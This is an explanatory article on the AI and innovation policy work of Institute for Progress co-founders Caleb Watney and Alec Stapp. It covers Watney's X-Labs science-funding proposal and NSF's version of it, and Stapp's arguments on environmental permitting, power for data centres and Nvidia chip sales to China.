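# Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp on AI policy

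## The two authors and the argument they share

Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp are American policy analysts who co-founded the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, D.C. IFP studies innovation policy, meaning the laws, budgets and public institutions that affect how fast a country discovers and builds new things. Both men hold master's degrees in economics, and both worked on growth, competition and regulation before turning to artificial intelligence (AI). Watney's work on AI is mainly about public funding for research, while Stapp's is mainly about energy, the advanced chips that train AI models, and permitting (the reviews and approvals a project needs before construction can start).

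### Careers and early writing

Watney studied business at Sterling College and economics at George Mason University in Virginia. He held a fellowship from 2015 to 2017 at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute attached to George Mason, according to the centre's *Caleb Watney*. He then led work on driverless cars, drones, robotics and AI at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and later directed innovation policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats.

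Stapp took a similar route. *Alec Stapp*, his profile at the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), begins with an operations job at a startup in Phoenix. He then held a Mercatus fellowship, earned a master's degree from George Mason and took a technology post at the Niskanen Center, a moderate think tank. He joined ICLE in March 2019 to work on antitrust, privacy and technology policy, and later became director of technology policy at the Progressive Policy Institute.

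Both wrote about the economics of AI before they had their own institute. In *Reducing Entry Barriers in the Development and Application of AI*, Watney (2018) addressed two concerns that people usually discussed separately. One was that Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple might become the only firms able to build the AI on which the economy would run. The other was that AI was spreading through the rest of the economy too slowly to raise productivity. Watney attributed both problems to a shortage of skilled people, data and specialised hardware, which government policy often made worse. Because giant firms can outbid startups and factory owners for scarce engineers, increasing the supply of these inputs should help small firms most and speed up adoption.

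His best evidence was about AI workers. Specialists at top firms were earning $300,000 to $500,000. The United States had 58,000 graduate students in computer science in 2015, and 79% of them came from abroad. The main way they could stay and work was an H-1B visa, but the annual cap on those visas had been reached every year for 16 years. Sponsoring one worker cost about $5,000 and required a good deal of paperwork, which is a small burden for a large company. Watney cited a survey in which foreign doctoral students in science and engineering were 45% more likely than American ones to want a startup job before graduating, but 50% less likely to take one afterwards. He proposed more visas, and a full tax deduction for training workers in new trades, since firms could already deduct the full cost of a robot.

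He wanted government agencies to publish more of their data, and he wanted clearer law on whether training a model on copyrighted text counts as fair use, the American exception that permits some unlicensed copying. He was much less prescriptive about chips. He warned that trade tension with China would hurt small firms most, because startups, unlike Apple, Google and Nvidia, could not move production home, but he set aside the case for bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States. He thought cloud computing was developing well, since it lets a startup rent specialised hardware by the month. But the clouds he praised belong to Amazon and Google, so startups rent their tools from the incumbents they are supposed to challenge, a tension he doesn't resolve.

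Watney then used the supply argument against antitrust action. He argued that breaking up the big firms might produce more innovation if their critics were right, but could wreck the companies responsible for a large share of productivity growth if the critics were wrong. He thought lowering entry barriers was less risky because new firms displace old ones only where they are more productive. He did not rule out antitrust enforcement later.

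In *Why Data Is Not the New Oil*, Stapp (2019) criticized the metaphor of data as oil, which he called "the dumbest meme in tech policy". Any number of firms can use the same data, whereas burning a barrel of oil uses it up. Datasets also differ from one another, while oil is a uniform commodity. A buyer knows what a barrel is worth beforehand, but a firm learns the value of a dataset only after combining it with others, so Stapp objected to privacy rules that make companies declare a purpose before collecting data. His point most directly relevant to AI is that data has diminishing returns. The first training data improves an algorithm a lot, and each further batch of the same size improves it less. He feared that lawmakers who took the metaphor literally would regulate data as they regulate commodities.

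The weakest of Stapp's seven points is that the average dataset is "worthless". He based it on resale prices, such as $0.0005 for one person's age, gender and location, compared with $56.49 for a barrel of oil. But he also said data is worth far more inside a particular business relationship than outside it. If so, resale prices are a poor guide to what data is worth to the company that holds it. The argument from diminishing returns, which Watney had made a year earlier, is also limited, because a firm with a thousand times more data can still end up with the better model even if each extra batch helps less than the last.

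### *Progress Is a Policy Choice*

Watney and Stapp founded the Institute for Progress (IFP) in 2021 and launched it on 20 January 2022 with a joint essay, *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022). In an interview that Khan summarises in *Caleb Watney*, Watney said they started a new think tank because innovation often needs new institutions, and because one without "legacy baggage" could talk to both Republicans and Democrats.

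The essay describes a long-term decline in American productivity growth since the 1970s, slowing scientific progress, and a subway extension in New York that costs up to 15 times as much per kilometre as one in other cities. Yet promising inventions were plentiful, including mRNA vaccines, cheap rocket launches, advanced geothermal power and AI models of molecules. Watney and Stapp blamed the gap on changes in government over fifty years. The country had added veto points, the stages at which somebody can block a decision, and polarisation had raised the stakes of every debate. The country had also failed to invest in state capacity, which Stapp defined in a 2024 book review, excerpted on American Affairs' *Alec Stapp* page, as "the ability of the government to accomplish its policy goals". As an example, they cited the federal government's moon landing in 1969 and its later failure to produce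 a simple diagnostic test properly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The evidence for this argument is fairly strong for construction but thinner for science. Cities elsewhere have the same tunnelling machines as New York, so a large difference in cost points towards institutions. The essay notes that scientific discoveries appear less fundamental even as spending rises, but this could also happen if researchers made the easier discoveries first. Watney and Stapp concede that surprisingly little is known about how the organisation of science affects its results, and they ask for experiments to find out.

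They then turn to the claim in the title. They argue that policy can be a roadblock, as when oil and gas drilling on public land gets easier regulatory treatment than geothermal drilling. Another of their examples overstates the problem. They ask why no new nuclear plant has opened since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began in 1975, but dozens of reactors entered service after that date, most of them projects already under way. They argue that policy can also be a catalyst. "Push" tools pay for research directly, as the federal government did with $139 billion in 2019. "Pull" tools reward results through prizes, milestone payments or advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, is one of their two leading cases. So they want a more active state as well as fewer obstacles.

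They also had to show that it was possible to change policy despite gridlock in Washington. They argued that Congress passes a good deal of legislation when the public is paying little attention. The Congress of 2019–2020 passed 233 substantive bills, and agencies make thousands of significant decisions a year with little publicity. They reasoned that even a small chance of improving a trillion-dollar bill has a high expected value.

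They used that reasoning to choose their causes. They borrowed a test from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good. Three issues met the test, which required them to be important, neglected and tractable.

The first was metascience, the study of how science is funded and organised, with the aim of improving it. Lead researchers reported spending 44% of their research time on grant paperwork, and their average age at the National Institutes of Health had risen from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008. Watney has kept working on the subject. In June 2026, he and Jenn Gustetic published a guide that sorts the field into six camps, from research integrity and open science to the economics of innovation and the founding of new institutions (Institute for Progress, *IFP Update*, 2026). They argue that most lasting reforms draw on several camps.

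Watney and Stapp's second cause was high-skilled immigration. Immigrants made up 18% of the workforce but produced 28% of high-quality patents. The two thought reformers neglected what a president could do without Congress. Their third cause was biosecurity. They called for better detection of new viruses and for factories ready to make mRNA vaccines.

The essay closes by placing IFP in a wider movement. Writers such as Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson were then calling for an "abundance agenda", and Abundance has since become the name of a political programme to remove barriers to building more housing, energy, infrastructure and technology. The programme has supporters on the centre-left and the centre-right, which suited IFP because it wanted to work with both parties.

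### From growth to AI

The essay mentions AI in only one sentence, in its list of promising discoveries, and gives it no programme of its own. By the time of the FAQ on its *Team* page, the Institute for Progress had added infrastructure and emerging technology, bringing its areas of work to five. But the essay already contained the premises for the founders' later views on AI, the most important of which is path dependence.

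Watney and Stapp meant by this that early accidents of place, culture and politics shape a technology for a long time, so where it first develops matters as much as what it is. They wanted the frontier to stay in a country that is big, open to immigrants and a liberal democracy, and they argued that only the United States is all three. Britain, Canada and Australia are too small, and China, India and Brazil each have a foreign-born population below 1%. Applied to AI, this argument is a reason to care which country trains the leading models, and therefore to care about chips and China. Watney himself made the link to immigration in the interview with Khan, where he argued that the United States needs talent from everywhere else because China has a far larger population than the Soviet Union had and a more capable economy.

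The argument depends on the United States remaining the country the essay describes. Watney and Stapp acknowledged in 2022 that recent trends had threatened the country's openness to immigrants, and Stapp was still raising that concern in 2026. When the Trump administration proposed an overhaul of American science that July, Fortune (2026) reported that he praised the proposal's funding experiments, some of which drew on IFP's recommendations, but criticized it over international scientists.

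The other premises apply to AI more simply. If policy can be a catalyst, government can pay for AI research that companies would neglect, which is the idea behind Watney's X-Lab proposal for independent research organisations. If policy is often a roadblock, the power lines and data centres that AI needs will face the same reviews that delay solar farms, a problem Stapp works on.

The essay gives less attention to danger. IFP's founding mission was to accelerate progress "while safeguarding humanity's future", but nearly all the safeguards in the essay are new technology: faster sequencing, wastewater monitoring, and more vaccine capacity. This approach works when the threat is a virus, but it gives less guidance when the technology being accelerated is the source of the danger.

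### Present posts and published record

Watney stepped down from running IFP in 2026. On 9 July, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy and an early backer of IFP, announced his appointment to a new post there in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). He oversees the funder's work on US AI policy, its Abundance & Growth Fund and its government relations, and is hiring a team of grantmakers for the AI portfolio. He remains on IFP's board.

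His reason resembles the closing appeal of the 2022 essay, which called for new science agencies, new pandemic defences and "even new think tanks". AI, he wrote, "may be the most consequential technology transition in modern history". He argued that handling it will take wise and capable institutions, many of which do not exist yet. He thinks philanthropy can help create them by having vetted ideas ready and thoughtful people present when decisions are made. He added that good outcomes are correlated, because progress on AI, housing, energy and science all depends on better institutions. AI, which was one sentence in a list in the 2022 essay, is now his leading argument for institutional reform, though the remedy he proposes has hardly changed.

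Stapp stayed at the Institute for Progress after Watney left. Its *Alec Stapp* page still gave his title as co-CEO in August 2026, though the "co-" may be out of date.

Watney and Stapp have very different written records on AI. Watney has explained his position at length. His Institute for Progress page lists, among other work, October 2023 testimony to a House committee on where federal money for AI research would achieve the most, a June 2025 response to the White House science office on AI research strategy, and an August 2025 paper on X-Labs and AI-driven science.

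Stapp's page listed twelve pieces in August 2026, the latest from November 2024. Five concern infrastructure, mostly environmental review and permitting, and four concern biotechnology and pandemics. None is about AI chips or data centres. IFP publishes a good deal on both, but other people write it. Ben Schifman wrote its June 2026 report on connecting AI data centres to the grid, and Saif Khan comments for it on chip exports. Stapp's own views on these subjects appear mostly in social media posts and interviews, which are shorter than Watney's papers, explain less of the reasoning, and go out of date quickly.

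## Watney on funding AI research for science

Watney's largest proposal on AI concerns how the government funds science, a subject on which he had already advised several federal bodies. In June 2023, he and Tim Hwang answered a request from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on how to assess the ethical, legal and social implications of new technologies. The title of their response, *How DARPA Can Proactively Shape Emerging Technologies*, fits the founders' view that early decisions about a technology have lasting effects. In June 2025, he co-wrote *Catalyzing a Golden Age*, a response from the Institute for Progress to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was preparing a national plan for AI research. Two months later, he published a plan for independent laboratories called X-Labs, and a federal agency has since adopted a version of it.

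### Why ordinary research grants suit AI badly

In *Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025), Watney argues that federal science grants are too small for AI research. Building an AI model of proteins or genomes takes machine-learning researchers, biologists and software engineers working full time with the same computers and data. They may have to change direction halfway through, because nobody knows at the start which approach will work. Most federal money instead goes to individual investigators for projects described in advance.

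He compares this with the R01, the standard research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds one lead scientist for three to five years. He gives its size as about $600,000, which is the total in the PDF of his essay but the yearly budget in the version on the Institute for Progress website. The yearly figure is more plausible, since $600,000 over five years would leave $120,000 a year, hardly enough to run a laboratory. A typical R01 is then worth $1.8 million to $3 million, and the smallest X-Lab, at $70 million over its term, would receive 23 to 39 times as much. If $600,000 were the total, the ratio would be more than a hundred. Watney's point still holds, but he gives no training cost for any AI model, so a reader can't tell how far short an R01 would fall.

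Watney also objects that universities rely on graduate students and postdocs, who move on after a few years, when AI projects need engineers and technicians who stay. He finds fault with the larger federal programmes too. DARPA and its health counterpart fund projects instead of institutions, and the national laboratories are powerful but bureaucratic. Centre grants from NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) require applicants to name their projects beforehand, and often end up funding a collection of separate professors.

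Watney cites three AI systems as positive evidence. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a protein in minutes, where experiments take months or years. GNoME proposed 2.2 million crystal structures, of which about 380,000 appear stable. Evo 2, trained on more than 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, identifies harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with over 90% accuracy. None of the three came from an R01-style grant. DeepMind made AlphaFold 2, its parent company Google made GNoME, and the Arc Institute, a California research centre funded by philanthropy, developed Evo 2.

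Two of the three were Google's, which somewhat weakens the case for a public programme. Watney replies that companies pursue products and shareholder value, so they will neglect data and tools that are useful to everyone but hard to sell. That is reasonable in general, but AlphaFold is an awkward example because a company paid for it. Ordinary grants also contributed more to AlphaFold than he acknowledges, because it was trained on protein structures that academic laboratories had spent decades working out and depositing in a public database. And he discusses no patient, well-funded institute that failed, so his examples can't show how often the approach works.

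It is also unclear which stage of science most needs funding now. Watney writes that GNoME made its predictions "in just 17 days". That figure seems to come from a companion experiment at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in which a robotic lab made about 40 compounds in 17 days. At that rate, one such lab would need more than four centuries to make all of GNoME's stable candidates.

If testing is that much slower than prediction, equipment to test candidates is worth more than another model that generates them. X-Labs could pay for either. Among other things, Watney hopes for "self-driving labs", which run experiments automatically. At least in materials science, the difference in speed strengthens the case for the part of his proposal that funds instruments and engineers, and weakens the case for the part that relies on GNoME.

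### The X-Labs proposal

Watney wants the government to fund 25 X-Labs, each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. The money would come as a block grant, which a lab can spend without getting approval for each project.

He proposes four types of award. X01 (Excellence) would fund institutes for basic science on the strength of their people and leave them largely alone. One of his models is the Arc Institute. X02 (Execution) would pay a team to remove one well-defined obstacle, such as a missing dataset or instrument. These teams would resemble focused research organisations, which are nonprofit startups with a limited lifespan. X03 (Experimentation) would fund organisations that make their own grants, using scouts to find good ideas before most experts agree on them. X04 (Exploration) would give a planning grant of $1 million to $3 million over two years to a team that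 isn't ready to run an institution.

NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy would each choose their own labs. Watney thinks that with few applicants to judge, the agencies could recruit excellent reviewers and trust the reviewers' taste. The agencies could also start without a new law by using Other Transaction Authority, which lets some agencies make flexible agreements outside ordinary grants and contracts. He concedes that writing such agreements takes expertise, and suggests bringing in people from DARPA and NASA.

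Twenty-five labs would cost $250 million to $1.25 billion a year, or $1.75 billion to $8.75 billion over seven years, excluding any planning grants. Watney puts this at "~1%" of the three agencies' combined science budgets. Scientific American describes NIH as a $48 billion agency, and *NSF experiments with new kind of science funding* gives NSF's 2026 budget as $8.75 billion. The labs would take 0.4% to 2.2% of those two budgets combined, or 1.3% at $30 million per lab, the middle of his range. Including the Department of Energy's science budget would lower these shares slightly. So 1% is a fair round number for medium-sized labs, but the most expensive version would cost about twice that.

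No more than 70% of labs could win a second term, so at least eight of the 25 would lose their grants. The cap stops the first winners from keeping the money indefinitely. But Watney also promises scientists stable jobs and institutional memory, and the cap would close some labs even if all of them did well. If it applied at every renewal, only about a third of the original group would still have funding after 21 years. Bell Labs, one of the historical models he lists, lasted from 1925 to 1996. The cap makes more sense for X02 teams, which ought to finish their work and close.

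He returned to the subject later that August in *American Science Should Take a Lot More Risks*, where he argued that scientific efficiency is mainly about the breakthroughs a country might be missing and less about the dollars it could save.

The plan began as a proposal for basic science in fields such as biotechnology, materials, energy and chronic disease. Watney's earlier paper, *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, described 20 labs, at $200 million to $1 billion a year, with the same four awards, cap and 1%. It mentioned Evo 2 alongside a brain atlas and a new kind of microscope. AI strengthens the case for large teams, but most of his complaints, such as slow grants and cautious reviewers, would apply without it.

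The earlier version is also clearer that NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy would reallocate the money from their existing budgets. This affects how far his growth figures support the proposal. Watney writes that scientific innovation accounts for about 50% of annual GDP growth and 25% of productivity growth since the Second World War, and that an extra dollar of public research returns about $2 to $5 in GDP. He links to work by the economist Benjamin Jones, the Royal Society and Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation.

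The two percentages are hard to reconcile. Innovation mainly works through productivity growth, which is one part of GDP growth, so it should explain a larger share of productivity growth than of GDP growth. Perhaps the 25% counts only publicly funded research. The $2 to $5 is Clancy's guess at the return on the next dollar rather than the average one, which is the right quantity for judging a larger research budget. If Congress added new money for X-Labs, the seven-year programme would raise GDP by between $3.5 billion and $44 billion. But if agencies take the money from other grants, the country gains only the difference between what the X-Labs produce and what those grants would have produced. None of Watney's growth figures measures that difference.

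### What the National Science Foundation adopted

NSF took up the idea within months. On 12 December 2025 it asked for comments on a programme then called Tech Labs, and Watney's employer, IFP, promoted the approach in the Wall Street Journal the same day. Jennifer Woods, who helps university researchers prepare grant proposals, pointed out the timing in Heterodox STEM's *The Institute for Progress and Science* (2026). She also noted that NSF had announced a partnership with IFP in 2023 to run experiments on how the agency reviews and funds research. Watney wrote in the Journal that the political moment was good because Republicans wanted to move some research away from universities and Democrats wanted results from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which had expanded NSF's role in technology.

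In May 2026 NSF launched the programme as X-Labs, with $1.5 billion over ten years. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), encouraged every federal research agency to do the same. NSF credited "established think tanks", among others, without naming any, but in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026), Daniel Correa of the Federation of American Scientists wrote that Watney's thinking had nudged the programme along. That July, OSTP's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) blamed slowing scientific productivity partly on dependence on "a narrow set of legacy institutions". Stapp liked its section on new institutions, and in Marginal Revolution's *Alec Stapp on the new Science report from Michael Kratsios* (2026) he called X-Labs "a bipartisan idea whose time has come".

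NSF kept the name and the legal mechanism but changed much of the design.

| | Watney, earlier version | Watney, August 2025 | NSF, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | At least 20 | 25 | No fixed number |
| Money per lab | $10–50 million a year | $10–50 million a year | Up to $1.5 million to prepare, then up to $50 million a year |
| Programme cost per year | $200 million–$1 billion | $250 million–$1.25 billion | $150 million on average |
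| Term | Seven years | Seven years | 9–12 months, then 2–3 years, then a renewal of variable length |
| Payment | Block grant | Block grant | After each completed milestone |
| Renewal | At most 70% | At most 70% | Review before each phase |

This is close to Watney's X02 award, with a preparatory phase that resembles X04, but it offers nothing like X03. NSF requires each team to name a specific mission, which rules out the open-ended institutes he wanted under X01.

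Teams get the independence Watney asked for. A lab must control its own hiring, spending and intellectual property without approval from a parent institution, and must be able to make decisions in days. But NSF pays an invoice only after it accepts that the team has reached a milestone. Milestones protect the public better than a block grant does, but they also give a lab a reason to keep to its original plan, and Watney thought freedom to change plans was essential for AI. NSF lets teams renegotiate, so that freedom depends largely on how readily it agrees.

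Watney had seen only the preliminary terms when he spoke to Clare Zhang, a science policy reporter. Zhang (2025) reported in *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams* that NSF was then planning awards of at least four years. Watney praised their size and flexibility, which would spare scientists the "constant rat race" of looking for the next grant, and said he would like to see the model used for "more blue sky, basic research". The final programme moved away from what he wanted, with a shorter first term and a focus on technology that private investors can later take over.

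AI has a smaller place in NSF's X-Labs initiative than in Watney's essay. Only one of the five topics NSF chose in 2026, on AI for physical systems, is mainly about AI, although the topic on scientific instruments includes AI-driven imaging. NSF told Zhang that it expected to pick one or two final teams per topic. At that rate it would fund five to ten labs, at $15 million to $30 million a year each. The preparatory phase was due to begin in December 2026, according to R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. NSF had listed no winning teams on its programme page by 3 December.

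### Objections to the model

Most of the criticism has been about money. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called the programme a "terrible idea" in Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’* (2026). He accused the Trump administration of cutting as much basic research as it could to put the money into an experiment. In June 2026 a leaked memo showed a 30% cut to one unit of NSF's mathematics and physics directorate, whose budget had been $260 million, and the biology directorate lost $200 million. Van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%* that unnamed sources suspected NSF of freeing up money for X-Labs, which had no funding in that year's budget.

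Correa denies this. He says the money comes from the budget of NSF's technology directorate, which runs X-Labs, and that the programme takes about 2% of the agency's budget. He isn't neutral, since he has championed focused research organisations since 2020, but the figures partly support him. The two cuts total about $278 million, nearly twice what X-Labs will spend in an average year, and preparatory awards of $1.5 million cost very little. X-Labs can't explain all of the cuts unless NSF set aside several years of payments at once. Still, Watney's selling point was that agencies could start without Congress. An agency that does so has to use its existing budget, and in 2026 NSF was doing that while its other programmes shrank.

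Correa also reports a worry about accountability. Watney's design gives a few officials and reviewers a lot of discretion over very large awards and requires little reporting afterwards, so it works only if people trust those who choose the recipients. The administration dismissed all 22 members of NSF's governing board in April 2026, and the agency had no confirmed director when it launched the programme. Watney acknowledged to Zhang that large grants make it more important to "bet on the right team", and that NSF would have to oversee the labs while leaving them room to work.

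Pierre Azoulay of MIT has questioned whether government is the right funder for independent labs at all. Watney's list of precedents gives Azoulay some support, since only four of its 15 organisations had a government among their main funders. Philanthropists or companies funded the rest. A foundation can accept a string of failures more easily than an agency that answers to Congress. Yet some of the better evidence for Watney's X01 awards comes from Azoulay's research on the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. As Correa describes it, that research found that funding "people not projects" did a good deal to produce novel work. The institute is a private charity, so the finding is compatible with Azoulay's scepticism about government funding.

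Watney's answer is to treat the programme as a test. He told Zhang that it is "not a true experiment unless there's some way for the thing to fail". He also said he expected NSF to collect data on whether the labs do better than ordinary grants would have. But with five to ten labs in unrelated fields, NSF will struggle to tell whether the results are due to the funding model or to the teams it happened to pick.

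## Stapp on energy, chips and competition with China

Stapp works on two physical inputs to AI, electricity and chips. He wants the government to make power lines and power plants easier to build, and to stop Nvidia from selling its better chips to China. The two positions fit together because China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips, while American companies can buy the chips but find it hard to connect them to the grid.

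### Environmental review and the courts

Stapp made his case about construction in *How to Stop Environmental Review from Harming the Environment*, which the Institute for Progress published in September 2022. The paper concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1969 law that requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. Issuing a permit counts as an action, so the law can cover a private wind farm or power line that needs federal land or approval.

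The agency first decides how much analysis a project needs. If projects of that kind rarely do harm, it grants a categorical exclusion, though even these took the Forest Service a median of 105 days in 2018. If the effects are unclear, it writes an environmental assessment. If they are clearly large, it writes an environmental impact statement. These statements took 4.5 years on average when Stapp was writing, and they cost the Department of Energy about $6 million each in 2016. Construction can't begin until the agency finishes.

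Opponents can then sue the agency for leaving something out. NEPA doesn't let a court reject a project for harming the environment, but a judge who finds the paperwork inadequate can issue an injunction that stops work while the agency fixes it. Once the agency reissues the statement, opponents can sue again. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* (2026) cites a study by Nikki Chiappa and colleagues at the Breakthrough Institute, which found that litigation delayed affected projects by an average of 4.2 years. Stapp thinks the threat of a lawsuit does more damage than the lawsuits themselves. Only a little over a tenth of NEPA cases produce an injunction, but agencies pad their statements to guard against one, and investors can't tell when they will be allowed to build.

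Stapp doubted that the usual remedy, a deadline for reviews, would help much, because an agency in a hurry writes a less thorough statement that is easier to challenge. He wanted courts to lose the power to issue injunctions two years after a review began, and he wanted to restrict lawsuits to people who had raised the issue during the review. He also wanted geothermal exploration to get the same exclusions as oil and gas, and federal regulators to approve power lines the way they already approve gas pipelines.

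The two-year clock starts when the review starts, but the average impact statement took 4.5 years, so for a typical large project the clock would run out before there was a decision to sue over. Stapp returned to the problem in *A Grand Bargain for Permitting Reform* (2023), written with Aidan Mackenzie, an infrastructure fellow at the Institute for Progress. Congress had just told agencies to finish impact statements within two years, so the paper suggested a three-year clock, which would leave a year for the courts. But 61% of impact statements still take more than two years, according to CSIS's *Qualified Infrastructure Authorization*. The paper also suggested an alternative, a clock of about six months that starts at the agency's final decision. That looks like the better design, since an agency can't use up the time by working slowly.

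In the bargain of the title, Republicans would get limits on lawsuits and Democrats would get more power lines between regions. One proposal would require each region to be able to exchange at least 30% of its power with its neighbours, but would let states and utilities choose which lines to build.

### How many projects NEPA holds up

Stapp's figures mostly describe a small group of large projects. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a paper for the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, analysed about 32,000 federal reviews involving energy. Agencies granted categorical exclusions in 91% of them, for fossil fuels and cleaner technologies alike. About 95% of American solar capacity is on private land, and most of it needs no NEPA review.

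His most striking example was offshore wind, with 42 megawatts operating, 932 under construction and 18,581 waiting for permits. But offshore wind farms are mostly in federal waters, so they are far more exposed to federal review than solar farms. He also noted that 42% of the Department of Energy's active NEPA projects involved clean energy, transmission or conservation, against 15% for fossil fuels. R Street Institute's *NEPA Revisions Would Undercut Infrastructure Projects* traces this comparison to a 2021 report by the same institute. The comparison counts reviews but doesn't measure how long they took, and a department that funds many clean energy projects will also review many.

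Stapp's 2022 paper gives the average length of an impact statement as 661 pages, while his 2023 paper gives it as 1,703. The larger figure probably includes appendices and the smaller one doesn't, although the 2022 paper describes 661 as the length with appendices.

Still, the 91% figure understates the problem. Zapatka and Landau point out that a few major projects can matter far more than their number suggests, and that some developers may choose private land to avoid a review. Stapp cites a similar case in which 33 state transport departments turned down federal highway money, partly to avoid NEPA. His argument is strongest for transmission. Developers have less choice about where a long power line goes, and he cites a review of more than 30 transmission projects, which took over ten years on average.

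### Power for data centres

None of these papers mentions AI, but data centres have since made the shortage of power lines more urgent. They will account for 38% of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030 but only 6% of the growth in China's, according to BloombergNEF projections in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*. By 2030 they will use almost 7% of American power and 2% of Chinese power. Beijing also plans data centres and power supply together. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that China's latest five-year plan treats computing as a load on the grid, and the government is steering data centres to western China, where they can absorb surplus solar and wind power.

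Congress is considering a trade much like the one Stapp and Mackenzie proposed. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act was awaiting a House vote at the end of November 2026. According to Heatmap, the bill would make utilities and grid operators plan and build a much larger transmission network, while narrowing NEPA and setting new deadlines for lawsuits. Stapp wrote in 2022 that most opponents already sue quickly and that the limit worth having was on injunctions, which suggests the new deadlines will achieve little by themselves.

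Other bills address some of the same issues. The SPEED Act, from Republican Bruce Westerman and Democrat Jared Golden, aims to shorten reviews and reduce litigation, according to C3 News Magazine's *The SPEED Act is an opportunity to align permitting policy*. A Senate bill, S. 4944, would set firm deadlines for decisions.

The Supreme Court and the White House have changed the law without Congress. In 2025 the Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency need only study the project under review, not other projects upstream or downstream. The White House has rescinded the regulations that told all agencies how to apply NEPA. Law360's *NEPA Reforms Can Fix Permitting Without Weakening Review* (2026) points out that agencies no longer share a single set of rules. Developers now depend more on whichever agency leads their review. Stapp saw this risk in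 2022, when he noted that some experts expected the first Trump administration's NEPA changes to slow energy projects for a while, because uncertainty about new rules would invite lawsuits.

Federal review is seldom the obstacle for data centres themselves, since fewer than 1% of proposed projects are on federal land. Developers cancelled more than 100 data centres in 2026 after local opposition, representing over $260 billion in planned investment, and the House bill would not change local zoning. The Roosevelt Institute (2023) made a similar objection about clean energy, arguing that reformers blamed environmental review for delays caused by grid connection and local zoning. To address local obstacles, Stapp proposed in 2022 that the federal government share the cost of energy projects in regions that streamlined their own permitting, with up to $500 million over ten years. That averages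 at most $50 million a year for the whole country, which seems far too little to change many local decisions.

Because connecting to the grid is so hard, data centre developers have announced more than 150 gigawatts of gas plants on their own sites, though only about 5 gigawatts were running and another 16 were under construction. The House bill would make the grid more attractive by speeding up transmission, but it would also ease permits for gas pipelines and make data centres pay upfront for grid upgrades. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that the new rules could double data centres' energy costs and add 10% to the cost of a project. It is unclear whether developers would go back to the grid on those terms.

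The Revolving Door Project, a left-wing watchdog, argues that weaker review would help fossil fuels most and harm communities that already live with pollution. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Progressives need a plan for permitting reform of their own* adds that nearly all major air pollutants have fallen since the environmental laws of the 1970s, and that residents of an industrial stretch of Louisiana recently used those laws to defeat two petrochemical plants.

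Stapp replies in Asterisk's *Moving Past Environmental Proceduralism*, a 2024 essay he wrote with Brian Potter, who studies infrastructure at IFP. They distinguish procedural laws such as NEPA, which require steps, from substantive laws such as the Clean Air Act, which limit what people may emit. They credit substantive laws with the big victories. Lead in American children's blood fell by 95% between 1978 and 2016 after the government restricted it in petrol and paint. A market in pollution permits cut acid rain, bringing benefits of $122 billion a year at a cost of about $3 billion. So Stapp and Potter would combine faster permitting with a price on greenhouse gases and stricter limits on soot.

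That is a good answer on pollution, provided Congress passes both halves. Heatmap's account of the House bill mentions provisions that would make gas pipelines easier to build, but no carbon price. Stapp and Potter offer less to a town that objects to a project for other reasons, such as noise or water use, which a national soot standard would not address.

### Chip sales to China

In December 2025, just after President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, Stapp called the decision a "massive own goal" in a post quoted in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*. He wrote that the H200 was six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip previously approved for export. He thought computing power was the main reason the United States was ahead of China in AI, and asked why the country would throw that advantage away.

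The US government had already reversed its policy twice on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed in response to American export controls. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* argued that H20 sales broke an existing rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers. In April 2025, shortly after the paper appeared, Nvidia disclosed that the government had reached the same conclusion. In July the administration decided to license the chip, and it later attached a 15% fee, as ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* describes. Trump approved the H200 on 8 December, with 25% of the revenue going to the government.

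Stapp's multiple is about right for raw processing speed. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H200 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and an H20 performs 148 trillion, a ratio of 6.7. But the H200 reads its memory only about 20% faster, and memory speed often limits how fast a company can run a finished model for its users. The sixfold gap therefore matters most for training new models.

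Decent evidence supports his larger claim that chips are what holds China back. The Institute for Progress reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia chips that it could buy legally at the time. Its use of Huawei chips then delayed its next model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. The H200 was not obsolete either. Stapp's colleague Tim Fist noted that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips of its generation.

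Supporters of the sales say a ban shuts American firms out of a market and pushes China to make its own chips. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argued that exports would take money from Chinese competitors, pay for research on the next generation of chips and keep Chinese AI companies on American technology. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress* reported a similar claim from Nvidia, that the H20 controls had held back only the United States.

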